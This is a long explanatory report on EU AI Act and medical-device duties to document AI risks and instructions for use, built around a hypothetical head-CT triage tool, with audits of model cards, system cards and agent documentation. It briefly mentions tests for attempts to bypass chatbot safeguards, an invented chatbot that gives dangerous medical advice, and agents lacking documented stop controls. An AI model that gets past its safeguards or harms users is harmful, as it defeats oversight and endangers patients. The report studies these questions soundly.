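
The remaining risk of each hazard, and of the whole system, must then be "judged to be acceptable". Article 9 doesn't specify what level of risk is acceptable or who decides. The developer judges first, and for a medical device, the certifying body can disagree. CEN-CENELEC are writing a standard, prEN 18228, to fill in the detail, but the draft also leaves the developer to set the level. It relies on a second unfinished standard, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The German public enquiry on prEN 18228 closed on 11 November 2026, and the text could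 still change.

Developers must also consider the knowledge, experience and training they can expect of the deployer. The head-CT developer can expect anyone who reads head scans to recognise most two-week-old bleeds, but it can't expect a locum to know that the tool may miss them, or to have attended a training session the previous March. If the safety argument depends on that knowledge, the developer has to supply it or change the design.

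Article 9 covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. Delays caused purely by a national shortage of radiologists fall outside this duty, because a software company can't fix the shortage. But a risk is covered if information would help reduce it, as with an unstaffed night shift, where the developer can tell the hospital that the system's safety case assumes a radiologist on duty.

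### Article 13: what the instructions must contain

The instructions for use must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", and deployers must be able to understand them. Concision and completeness conflict. A complete set of results by scanner, age group and type of bleed might take 60 pages, and the Act doesn't specify how much to leave out.

The European Commission's *Article 13* lists the minimum that developers must tell deployers, including the system's intended purpose, the accuracy the developer has tested and expects, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. The developer must also describe situations in which normal use or foreseeable misuse could endanger people. It must report results for particular groups of people only "when appropriate". The age of a bleed is plainly a circumstance that affects accuracy, so it is covered even if a developer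 argues that an older bleed is a type of injury and not a group of people.

The developer doesn't clearly have to quantify that effect. A statement as general as "Accuracy may be lower for older bleeds" could meet the wording of that point. The sample below for version 4.0 of the head-CT tool is more specific. Its figures are hypothetical, and the miss rates are 95% upper limits from the developer's test.

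| What the instructions must cover | Line in the head-CT manual |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | This tool changes the order in which radiologists read head scans. It does not diagnose. A radiologist must read every scan. |
| Accuracy | The tool missed none of 1,000 bleeds in our test. It could still miss up to 0.3% of bleeds like those we tested. |
| Circumstances that affect accuracy | Bleeds 10 to 21 days old can look as grey as the brain. We tested only 40. The tool found them all but could miss up to 7% of such bleeds. |
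| Foreseeable misuse | No flag does not mean no bleed. If a patient over 65 has fallen in the past three weeks, read the scan within an hour, flagged or not. |
| Groups of people | We have not tested the tool on anyone under 18. Do not use it for them. |
| Input data | Use scans without contrast dye from the two scanner models listed on page 2. The list shows "not analysed" beside any scan the tool could not process. |
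| Interpreting the output | The tool flags about 3 in 100 scans that show no bleed. If 5% of your scans show a bleed, more than a third of flags will be false alarms. |
| Human oversight | Keep a radiologist on duty at all times. The timer moves a scan to the top of the list after 45 minutes but cannot make anyone open it. If you move a scan yourself, the tool will leave it there. |
| Updates | These figures apply only to version 4.0. We will send new ones before any update. |

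The percentage of flags that are false depends on how common bleeds are among a hospital's scans. If 500 of 10,000 scans show a bleed, the system produces about 500 correct flags from those and about 285 false ones from the other 9,500, so 36% of its flags are false. A hospital that scans many patients with minor injuries would find bleeds in a smaller share of scans and see a higher percentage of false flags.

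The developer's sales claims also have to match the intended purpose stated in its instructions. The Act's definition of intended purpose covers the use the developer specifies in the instructions, the technical documentation and "promotional or sales materials and statements", as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. If a brochure promises that doctors can safely leave unflagged scans until morning, then leaving them is arguably part of the intended purpose, whatever the manual says. The developer would have to show that the tool is safe for that use and couldn't dismiss the practice as misuse.

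### Articles 14 and 26: the people who oversee the system

Article 13 requires the developer to inform the deployer, so the developer could comply with a manual that only the hospital's purchasing department reads. The European Commission's *Article 14* also requires the developer to provide the system in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

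Some of these requirements affect the design of the head-CT tool. A radiologist can't effectively override a queue that undoes manual changes, or correctly interpret a list that shows the same blank space for both "no bleed found" and "not analysed". Awareness of automation bias is harder to design for, and a developer might only put a sentence about it in the manual. The Act doesn't require evidence that such a sentence changes how radiologists read scans.

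Human oversight is meant especially for risks that remain after the developer has met the other requirements. This leaves the hardest risks to a radiologist who may be tired, although engineers rank measures that rely on people last. The Act requires a second person only for certain biometric identification systems, not for medical scans. Two qualified people must normally confirm a biometric match separately before anyone acts on it.

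The hospital's own duties are in the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must use the system according to the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The line "Keep a radiologist on duty at all times" would therefore become more than advice. The rule gives a developer some reason to write demanding instructions, because a hospital that can't meet them is the one breaking the Act. (Whether the developer is liable for a poor warning is a separate question.)

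Article 26 also requires deployers to report back to the developer. A hospital that identifies a serious incident, including one that indirectly leads to death or serious harm, must immediately inform the developer and then the authorities. If it has reason to think that following the instructions could create a serious risk, it must report this and suspend use. The duty is weaker for near misses. If a radiologist finds a bleed that the system did not flag in time to prevent a serious incident, the hospital has to report the miss only "where relevant".

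### Article 4: training staff to use AI

Article 4 applies to almost every AI system, including those that aren't high-risk, and is already in force. It originally required developers and deployers to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this requirement, so developers and deployers must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Parliament and the Council justified the change by citing the burden on smaller companies.

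The duty still extends to other people who use the system on the organisation's behalf, which would include locums and an outside night service. The organisation must also take account of their existing knowledge and the setting where they use the system. But a hospital could probably comply with an hour-long general online course on AI that never mentions older bleeds. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a note by the law firm White & Case, concludes that businesses now face less risk if individual employees lack the necessary AI literacy.

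Article 26 still contains the stricter requirement that people overseeing a high-risk system have the necessary training. Until that requirement takes effect, the AI Act itself requires little specific training for the head-CT tool.

### When the high-risk rules apply

The main rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, which entered into force six days before that date, postponed them, mainly because standards and national authorities weren't ready.

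| Systems | Main high-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for recruitment, education or credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products, or regulated as products themselves | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The head-CT tool is a medical device, so the 2028 date applies to it. But the stand-alone list also includes systems for triaging emergency patients, and if the tool counts as one, the 2027 date could apply.

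Products already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until the developer significantly changes their design. One lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt later units of the same model. So if version 4.0 goes on sale in 2027, the company could keep selling it after August 2028 without writing Article 13 instructions, unless the date for public authorities applies. If the company then redesigns the model to catch more older bleeds, it might have to comply with all the requirements at once. That could discourage a developer from making a safety improvement.

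Medical devices may not stay under these rules. The European Parliament and Council told the Commission to specify by August 2027 where product law already gives equivalent protection, so that it can limit the matching requirements of the AI Act. They also moved machinery to a separate list, where most of the Act doesn't apply directly and the Commission has to write AI requirements into machinery law instead. MedTech Europe, the device industry's association, reports that Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements for devices into product law too, but that the Council wanted to keep both sets of rules and prevailed.

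A separate reform could still change this. On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed simplifying the rules for medical devices (European Parliament, 2025). The proposal would move them to the same list as machinery, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. The high-risk requirements would then cover devices only if the Commission adopted further rules to apply them. Parliament's health committee largely kept the original proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the full Parliament will vote in December 2026. A company writing the head-CT manual today can't be sure that Article 13 will ever apply to it directly.

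### What medical-device law already requires

The hospital would still get a manual, because device law has required one for decades. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, manufacturers must reduce risks in much the same order as in Article 9, with safety information and training last. They must also tell users about any residual risks and list them in the instructions as limitations, contraindications, precautions or warnings. ISO 14971 also requires manufacturers to tell users about significant residual risks. These rules cover the risk of missing an older bleed, but they are less explicit than Article 13 about accuracy figures and what affects them.

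A binding US regulation for software that triages medical images is more specific than either. The labelling, which includes the manual, must describe situations in which the software may fail or perform worse than expected. It must also summarise the tests, with confidence intervals and separate analyses for relevant factors such as lesion characteristics and imaging equipment. A developer selling the head-CT tool in the US would struggle to justify reporting a single performance figure for all bleeds.

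The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also published draft guidance in January 2025 for all kinds of AI-enabled devices. It recommends that labelling explain what the AI does, how well it performs, including in subgroups, and its known limits. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, a law firm's commentary, adds that the FDA wants developers to describe the model openly and monitor its performance after release. In February 2026 the final version was still unpublished and on the lower-priority of the two lists in the FDA's agenda. Even final guidance doesn't bind companies.

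Users also need to know about updates. A US manufacturer can get advance approval for a plan of future changes, such as retraining a model within set limits. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that such a plan includes labelling or notification requirements, so users should learn that the product has changed. Similarly, the AI Act requires the instructions to describe any changes that the developer planned when the system was first assessed.

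In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on software that supports clinical decisions. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA updates two digital health final guidance documents* describes a shift from the more detailed labelling the agency had expected before to the information most relevant to a decision, partly to avoid overloading doctors. The criteria discussed there exempt some software from device regulation and don't cover tools that analyse images, such as the head-CT tool. Overload is still a concern for that tool, because a radiologist on a night shift will look at the scan list more often than at the manual.

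### Whether an instruction counts as reducing risk

European regulators and the international standard's writers have disagreed about whether the developer may record a lower risk when the manual is clear and the radiologist has read it.

ISO 14971 has long listed information for safety as the third way to control a risk. The 2012 European edition kept the international text but added annexes on where that text departed from EU device law. One annex told manufacturers not to claim any additional risk reduction from information they give to users. The reasoning was that the law required manufacturers to inform users of residual risks, which by definition remain after all the control measures, so the information couldn't be one of those measures.

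For example, an earlier version of the head-CT tool misses 25 bleeds a year at one hospital, and one of those 25 patients suffers serious harm. The developer has decided to accept no more than one such injury every two years, so it adds the instruction to read certain scans within an hour. It assumes that following the instruction always prevents the harm.

| How the developer treats the instruction | Serious injuries a year | Within the limit of 0.5? |
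|---|---|---|
| Gives it no credit, as in the 2012 European edition | 1 | No |
| Assumes radiologists follow it 66% of the time | 0.34 | Yes |
| Assumes radiologists follow it 20% of the time | 0.8 | No |

The European reading requires the developer to improve the design, while the international one allows it to release the tool if it can defend the 66%. A developer under pressure to launch may find that figure easy to believe. The European reading prevents this by leaving instructions out altogether. But instructions that people follow do prevent injuries, so this position is factually wrong, and it could lead a developer to treat a well-tested instruction as no better than a careless one.

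The legal argument for the 2012 position also wrongly treats everything in a manual as disclosure of residual risk. "Could miss up to 7% of such bleeds" describes a residual risk, but "Read the scan within an hour" is an instruction that lowers the risk when the radiologist follows it. ISO's 2020 guidance on the standard distinguishes instructions for action from information about the risk that remains. The 2017 device regulation also separates them, listing safety information among the ways to reduce risk and requiring disclosure of residual risks in a separate sentence. The European edition of the 2019 standard no longer includes the 2012 objection.

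The AI Act is less precise, because Article 9 counts all the information that Article 13 requires as a risk management measure, including plain statements of accuracy. A developer could therefore list the 7% figure as a measure in its hazard log, although stating the figure doesn't get any scan read sooner. To justify claiming that an instruction reduces risk, the developer would need evidence of how often people follow it, which the Act doesn't explicitly require.

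### England's paired hazard logs

None of these laws gives the hospital a right to the developer's hazard log. The AI Act requires the developer to give the hospital instructions, but the technical file is for the authorities. The English health service goes further with two standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it.

Under the 2018 versions, the manufacturer must appoint a registered clinician trained in risk management as its clinical safety officer. The manufacturer must also keep a hazard log, write a clinical safety case report and make both available to the hospital. Before the software goes live, the hospital must appoint its own safety officer and produce its own log and safety case. It can start from the manufacturer's documents, but it must assess the software where people will use it.

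Two entries for the head-CT tool show why the second log is useful:

| | Developer's log | Hospital's log |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A scan with an older bleed gets no flag and waits in the queue | The same scan arrives on a Sunday night, when a remote service reads for three hospitals |
| Measure | The timer moves the scan to the top after 45 minutes | The remote service has its own list, which the timer can't reorder, so a radiographer phones after 45 minutes |
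| What remains | Someone must be on duty to open the scan | The radiographer may be busy with another patient |

The developer didn't know about the remote list, so it couldn't have written the second entry. The hospital might not have thought of the second entry without the first. The hospital can also see which measures the developer has left to it, whereas a manual may present the same measures as general good practice.

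The arrangement depends on a hospital having a safety officer with the time and knowledge to question a model's test results. A hospital could instead just copy the developer's log under its own letterhead, and a hurried inspector might accept it. The standards don't show how many hospitals do the work properly, so finding out would require evidence from hospitals.

### Developers who build on someone else's model

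Many AI products use a general-purpose model from another company, and the product's developer may know little about how that company trained or tested it. Suppose the head-CT company adds a language model that summarises each patient's referral letter and displays the summary beside the scan. If the summary leaves out "fell two weeks ago", the radiologist misses the detail that should have prompted a faster reading.

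Under Article 53 of the AI Act, the company that supplies a general-purpose model must give developers who build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations. The required minimum includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, input and output formats and sizes, and the type and origin of its training data, but not its error rates on particular tasks. The supplier can protect trade secrets, and free open-source models are exempt from this duty unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. These rules have applied since August 2025, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the 2026 amendments did not delay them.

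Article 25 also requires suppliers of components in high-risk systems to agree in writing with the system's developer on the information and technical access the developer needs to comply with the Act. Under another paragraph, a company whose AI system someone else turns into a high-risk one must cooperate and share information, unless it has clearly stated that its system may not be changed in this way. A sentence to that effect in the terms of use can end the duty to hand over documents. The 2026 regulation added fines for breaching either duty, and these take effect along with the other high-risk rules.

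Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, examined what this means for a hypothetical recruitment system that uses another company's model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up shortlists. Working with developers and compliance staff at a bank, they turned Articles 9 to 15 into a checklist of questions for the system's developer. They conclude that this developer is responsible for final compliance but may be unable to get the technical information needed to demonstrate it. Recruiters using the system then struggle to oversee it. The researchers illustrate the checklist with only a simplified example and leave measuring its effect to future work.

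Punzi and colleagues focus on information that the supplier holds, but a developer can also learn a lot from its own tests. Without knowing anything about the training data, the head-CT company could run the language model on 1,000 old referral letters and count how often it omits a fall. The company could report that figure in the manual, but it would hold only for the version tested, so the written agreement should also require the supplier to give notice before replacing the model.

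## Audits of documents: which limits developers write down

The sample manual for version 4.0 states that the head-CT tool could miss up to 7% of older bleeds. To find out how often real developers publish such limits, researchers list the items a good document would contain and count how many appear in the developers' documents. The counts are mostly low, but operators often receive different documents from the public ones, so how worrying this is depends on which documents the researchers could get.

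### Model cards

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its intended use and performance. Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, encourages them to write model cards. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined the cards on the site in October 2022.

Fewer than half of the 74,970 models (32,111) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A program searched each card for keywords to identify which sections the developer had filled in.

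| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39.0% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47.0% |

Only about 7% of the models, counting those without a card, had a section on limitations. The share of cards with such a section was also falling.

The researchers then sorted the sentences in these sections by topic. About 27% of the limitations sections, or about one in 20 of all cards, discussed limits of the model itself, such as the longest text it can process or a bias it may have inherited from an older model. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, for example that a medical model is not a diagnostic tool. A disclaimer may protect the developer in court, but a doctor can't learn from it which patients the model gets wrong. The evaluation sections also lacked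 detail and tended to give one result for the whole test set. A card written that way for the head-CT tool would give no separate result for older bleeds.

A keyword search can miss a limit that a developer describes under another heading, and it can count a section that contains only one vague sentence. A smaller audit, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), checked 100 Hugging Face cards for 11 categories of information and graded how thoroughly the cards covered each one. More than 90% of the cards described the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics, and roughly 60% mentioned uses outside the model's scope. The cards often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in detail. The two audits used different samples and different tests, so they don't show whether cards improved between 2022 and 2025.

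### Medical devices in the United States

Medical devices should be better documented, because a company must convince a regulator before selling one. The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence behind its decisions. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) reviewed the summaries for 691 AI devices that the agency cleared between 1995 and July 2023, about three quarters of them for radiology. Six of the researchers used a shared codebook to record what each summary contained.

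| What the summary states | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people or cases in the study | 323 | 46.7% |
| Sensitivity (the share of true cases the device finds) | 166 | 24.0% |
| Separate results for any group of patients | 60 | 8.7% |
| Any risk to health | 42 | 6.1% |
| Separate results by age | 37 | 5.4% |
| Demographic make-up of the people in the study | 31 | 4.5% |

A summary met the requirement to state a risk if it listed any error or harm associated with the device, even one as general as a false negative, yet 94% of summaries failed. The items about patients mainly cover sex, age and ethnicity, so a head-CT summary could give results for all of these without mentioning that the tool performs poorly on two-week-old bleeds.

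Summaries from 2021 onwards included an assessment of demographic bias more often than earlier ones (19.3%, up from 2.5%), but fewer gave results from a safety assessment (13.4%, down from 36.8%). A later audit, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, covered the 168 devices from 2024. It found that 15.5% of the summaries reported race or ethnicity, and fewer than a fifth gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity.

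These summaries can't include accidents that happen after a device goes on sale. Lin and colleagues found those in a separate FDA database, which held 489 reports about 36 of the devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. The other 655 devices had no reports, which could mean that nothing went wrong or nobody reported it. The researchers also found 113 recalls. One was for labelling that lacked precautionary statements, and another was for low sensitivity that delayed diagnosis and treatment, as a missed bleed would.

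### Medical devices in Europe and Japan

European buyers have even less public information. According to *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism*, EU device law requires a public summary of safety and performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, so most AI devices don't have one. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* reports that a search of the EU's device database for commercial tools that detect bleeding in the brain gave no comprehensive results. When asked why, representatives of the European Commission confirmed that the database lacked detailed public information on AI tools for radiology.

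In *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024), Fehr, Citro and colleagues examined what companies had made public about 14 radiology products in the EU's second-highest risk class, including websites and open-access papers. They collected the documents in January 2023, and the lead author answered 55 questions about each product, giving one point for full information and half a point for partial. Scores ranged from 6% to 61% of the maximum, with a median of 29%.

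All 14 products had at least some public information about the software's inputs and outputs, and ten had performance results. Only one had any information about potential harm from wrong predictions. Six had caveats about the medical settings in which the product had or hadn't been validated, and four had caveats about groups of patients. Another scorer might have awarded some half-points differently, but that would hardly change the count of one in 14. However, the search lasted at most ten minutes on each company's website.

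Four of the 14 products were in the EU database, and only one of those had an entry in the database's field for critical warnings. The entry stated that the product only assists diagnosis and that a qualified professional should make the final decision. That product scored 8%, the second-lowest of the 14. A radiologist could learn from the warning who is responsible for the diagnosis, but not which X-rays to check more carefully.

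Package inserts are closer to what an operator would read. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examined inserts for products approved in Japan and found none with results by age, sex or ethnicity. Only three products, or 15%, gave results for different makes of scanner. One of these, a lung nodule detector, found 65% of nodules on GE scanners and 69% on Canon scanners, and its false alarms ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient depending on the make. A hospital can use the figures for its own scanners to estimate how many false alarms its radiologists will have to dismiss.

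Scientific papers fill some of the gaps, but *Artificial intelligence in radiology* notes that only 36 of 100 radiology products certified in the EU had any peer-reviewed evidence by 2020. A more recent review, *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, found 545 validation studies of commercial products, of which only 77 gave both the number of patients in a demographic group and the results for that group.

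### General-purpose models

A developer can't list every setting in which a general-purpose model might fail, but it can publish the risks it tested for and the results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. Scores averaged 41 and ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM.

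Companies published more about their models' capabilities than about their risks. Twelve of the 13 published tests of their model's capabilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. Three published evidence that their safeguards worked. All 13 published their terms of use.

The total score is a poor guide for a deployer. Of the 100 indicators, 34 concern how the company built the model, including its water use and staff organisation. Other indicators matter more to a company building on the model. OpenAI scored only 35 overall, but it got full marks for information on protective measures that customers and its own products can use. At least six of the 13 companies did not disclose how they number and retire versions, which the head-CT developer would need to know if it used one of their models to summarise referral letters.

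The average had been 58 in 2024, but the fall doesn't prove that companies became more secretive, because the researchers replaced or revised 91 of the 100 indicators, made some of them stricter and scored a different set of companies. The number of companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 14 to seven, which is better evidence of reluctance. AI21 Labs, which had published its energy use in 2024, stopped doing so.

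### Agents and their system cards

An AI agent can act on a person's behalf, for instance by sending emails or changing records, so the people supervising it need to know when it might do the wrong thing and how to stop it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 items of information about each of 30 widely used agents, as of 31 December 2025. Each specialist handled their own group of items, and a second person checked every entry.

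Eight of the 45 items concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, making 240 entries for the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these (56%). The share was highest, at 66%, for the platforms that businesses use to build agents for their own staff and customers. Twenty of the 30 agents had documentation on how to pause or stop them. Four had none, even though they can work without supervision. The researchers mostly read documents and did not test how the agents behaved, so these four may still have a stop button, but an operator shouldn't have to look for it during an emergency.

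Only four agents had their own system card, which covers the whole product, including its tools and safeguards. The others had at most a model card, which covers only the underlying model. A model card leaves out much of what affects an agent's mistakes, such as what the agent can access and which actions need approval.

OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent, a 2025 product that can use websites, has to serve many kinds of reader. According to Staufer and colleagues, it reports tests for invented facts, unfair treatment, attempts to bypass the safeguards, help with weapons or cyberattacks, and the ability to act autonomously. Suppose a hospital wants to use the agent to book follow-up scans. The results on invented facts could persuade it to have a clerk check each booking. The results on weapons don't help the clerk, but regulators and researchers need them to judge whether the product should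 be on sale. The hospital would also need to know how often the agent books the wrong patient, and it would probably have to measure that itself.

In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) criticise most system cards for concentrating on the model and omitting the parts around it, such as connections to databases, stored conversations and access controls. If an assistant can search an organisation's files, the main risk may be that it shows one employee a document meant for another. An administrator can prevent that, provided someone has explained how the permissions work.

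### Adding a hazard log to the system card

Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat propose a "hazard-aware" system card that the developer updates with every release. The card would first describe the system, its components and its intended use. A hazard log would then list potential harms, the probability of each and the safeguards against it. A third part would list the security and safety problems fixed in the current version. Each hazard would have a permanent number, as security flaws in software already do, so that a developer and an operator, such as a hospital, could be sure they meant the same hazard.

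The head-CT developer's entry might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|
| Identifier | ASH-2027-0003 |
| Hazard | A scan showing a bleed 10 to 21 days old gets no flag |
| Probability | Up to 7% of such bleeds; the tool missed none of 40 in the test |
| Safeguard | A timer moves any unread scan to the top of the list after 45 minutes |
| Change in this version | Retrained with more older bleeds |

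This would give the hospital far more information than the public summaries in the audits do. But none of the required parts is an instruction to the operator, so the developer would have to add the line about reading certain patients' scans within an hour.

The proposal includes an invented example but no trial. In the example, users of a health chatbot discover that it gives dangerous medical advice if they mention celebrity wellness trends. The developer assigns the hazard a number, strengthens a filter, changes the chatbot's standing instructions and publishes a new card that lists the changes. The sample entry lists the stronger filter but includes no figure for how often it still fails. The entry's link to the incident report is internal, so customers couldn't read the report.

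Software would generate most of the card as engineers build the product, and a customer's software could read it. A company could then automatically block any product whose log contains a hazard without a recorded safeguard. That might encourage developers to address hazards, but it could also encourage them to log fewer hazards, since a product with an empty log would pass. The check would work only if someone also examined how the developer had looked for hazards.

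### What the auditors couldn't see

A product may score low in an audit of public documents even if the manual in the hospital describes its limits. US rules require the labelling of triage software to describe situations in which it may fail, so a radiology department may have a warning that the FDA's public summary leaves out. European manufacturers also have to give evidence to the bodies that certify their products, but that evidence isn't public.

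Staufer and colleagues recorded "none found" when they saw no information and "none" only when they could confirm that something didn't exist. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Wan and colleagues got more replies, and the average score rose by almost ten points after companies had seen their draft scores and clarified or added information. Some information that seems secret is therefore information that companies hadn't published clearly, or at all, until researchers asked for it.

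In other cases the developer may have no results to disclose. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, a review whose title gives its main result, covers the FDA's list up to December 2025. An auditor who finds no mention of older bleeds in a device's documents can't tell whether the company is withholding its results or never tested for them. A company that has results could publish a warning immediately, but one that never tested would have to run the tests first.

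High scores can also mislead. HubSpot, whose platform lets businesses build agents, reports that an outside firm tested its security, but Staufer and colleagues found neither the method nor the results. An auditor could give credit for outside testing even though customers would have no information to act on. *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* points out that an FDA summary can report results for different groups of patients without making clear who is responsible for addressing harm to them. An audit would be more useful if it scored whether an operator could do something differently after reading the entry, which none of these audits did.

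### Why developers stay silent

Companies have a legal reason to say little about risks. Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting risks could make lawsuits more likely, whereas terms of use can help a company defend itself. This would explain why all 13 companies published terms of use and only four published timely results on risk. A written record can also count against a developer that knew about a hazard and did nothing. But a developer that knew and kept quiet could look worse in court than one that warned its customers, so legal risk is at least as much a reason to fix hazards as to hide them.

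Trade secrets are a better reason for withholding some facts than others. Details of training data could help a competitor or, during the current copyright disputes, the other side's lawyers. The 7% figure for older bleeds reveals almost nothing about how the developer built its model. Sidhpurwala and colleagues also argue that companies classify too much of their data as secret, since most training data come from public sources. (Red Hat's business is open-source software, so they have an interest in this view.)

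The security argument applies only if someone could exploit the weakness. Publishing the exact wording that gets a chatbot past its safeguards would help attackers. Sidhpurwala and colleagues would publish the general hazard but share the wording only through trusted channels, as security researchers often do with software flaws. The argument doesn't apply to the head-CT tool's main weakness, which involves two-week-old bleeds, because attackers couldn't exploit it.

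Some companies that declined to take part in the transparency index gave more practical reasons. One said its team was too busy, and another said such transparency wasn't appropriate for a company selling to businesses. Writing a card needn't take long. Liang and colleagues had a Hugging Face employee write detailed cards for 42 popular models with little or no documentation, and each took about 40 minutes. For a medical device, gathering the evidence takes most of the time, since finding 1,000 older bleeds to test on would take years.

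The same experiment provides some evidence on whether documentation puts customers off. Liang and colleagues compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after they added the cards, using 92 similar models as a control group. Downloads of the newly documented models rose moderately. But the cards also explained how to use the models, so the rise doesn't show how people react to a bad result.

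A private report to a regulator avoids many of these problems. The regulator can examine trade secrets without passing them on. But Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* warns that new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly rely on this kind of disclosure. If the 7% figure stays in the regulator's files, neither the radiologist nor a hospital deciding which tool to buy will know about it.

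Being honest about a tool's limits could even lose a company the sale. Suppose two companies have equally good tools. Both advertise a miss rate of at most 0.3%, but one adds that the rate could be 7% for older bleeds. A hospital comparing the brochures might choose the other. Customers can remove this disadvantage by asking every company the same question. The three highest scorers in the transparency index all sell mainly to businesses, and Wan and colleagues think this is partly because such customers take on some of the risk and want to know about it. A hospital could require every bidder to report results on older bleeds, and a company that had left them out of its brochure would then have to provide them or explain why it had none.

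## Experiments on warnings, instructions and training

Experiments can show whether a warning changes what people do. Even if the head-CT tool's manual gives the 7% figure for older bleeds and the hospital repeats it in training, the radiologist on the night shift may still read scans as before.

### From noticing a warning to acting on it

Mayhorn and Wogalter's *Preface to the Special Issue* (2010) describes a widely used model of how warnings work. A source, such as a manufacturer, sends a message through a channel to a receiver. The receiver has to notice the warning, attend to it long enough to take it in, understand and remember it, believe it, be motivated to follow it, and then act. Failure at any step stops the process. The surroundings also affect the process, including the lighting, other text on the label and what other people are doing. Conzola and Wogalter (2001) used the same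 model to organise the research on workplace warnings.

Here is how 100 radiologists might respond to an instruction to read a scan within the hour if the patient is over 65 and has recently fallen. The percentages are hypothetical, and each applies only to the radiologists who completed the previous step.

| Step | Share who get through | Radiologists left |
|---|---|---|
| Comes across the instruction | 80% | 80 |
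| Understands it | 90% | 72 |
| Remembers it when such a scan arrives | 80% | 58 |
| Believes it matters for this patient | 85% | 49 |
| Opens the scan ahead of the flagged ones | 70% | 34 |

At most 30% of the people who reach each step drop out there, but these losses add up, and two thirds of the radiologists don't follow the instruction. That would leave the earlier version of the tool above the developer's limit of one serious injury every two years.

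The table also shows that making the instruction easier to follow would help more than making it easier to understand. If the developer rewrote the instruction so that everybody understood it, 38 radiologists would follow it instead of 34. If the hospital instead made it easier to open an unflagged scan first, so that 90% of those who reached the last step did so, 44 would follow it.

### What experiments on warning labels found

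*Two Essays on Customer Protection Initiatives* (Purmehdi, 2016) combined 243 results from 66 papers on consumer warning labels, more than three times as many results as the previous large meta-analysis. The studies had 33,243 participants and covered products such as cigarettes, alcohol and household chemicals. A journal version appeared in 2017 as *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers*.

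The results are correlations, where 0 means that the label made no difference. Having a label, compared with having none, gave a correlation of 0.24. If half the participants in a study saw a label and half of all participants behaved safely, a correlation of 0.24 would mean that 62% of the people with the label behaved safely, against 38% of those without it.

Purmehdi separated labels that tell people how to use a product safely from labels that tell them to cut down or stop.

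| Effect on | "Use it safely" labels | "Cut down or stop" labels |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Comprehension | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Recall | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Judgment of the hazard | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Behaviour | 0.39 | 0.18 |

The effects of the "cut down or stop" labels shrink at later steps in the chain, as expected. The safe-use labels don't follow this pattern, because they changed behaviour more than opinions. Someone may follow a label's instruction to wear gloves without changing their opinion of the chemical. Multiplying the figures in a column, as in the radiologist example, would not be valid here because different studies measured different steps.

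Purmehdi suggests that safe-use labels work better because the harm is believable and often immediate, such as a burn to the eye, and because following the label lets people carry on with what they wanted to do. The instruction about older bleeds has the form of a safe-use instruction, but the harm falls on a patient whom the radiologist may never meet, and following the instruction means leaving flagged scans unread for longer. It would therefore be wrong to assume that the 0.39 applies unchanged in a hospital.

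Results also vary widely around the average. For behaviour, a single new study could plausibly find anything from −0.30, where the label backfires, to 0.88, where almost everyone follows it.

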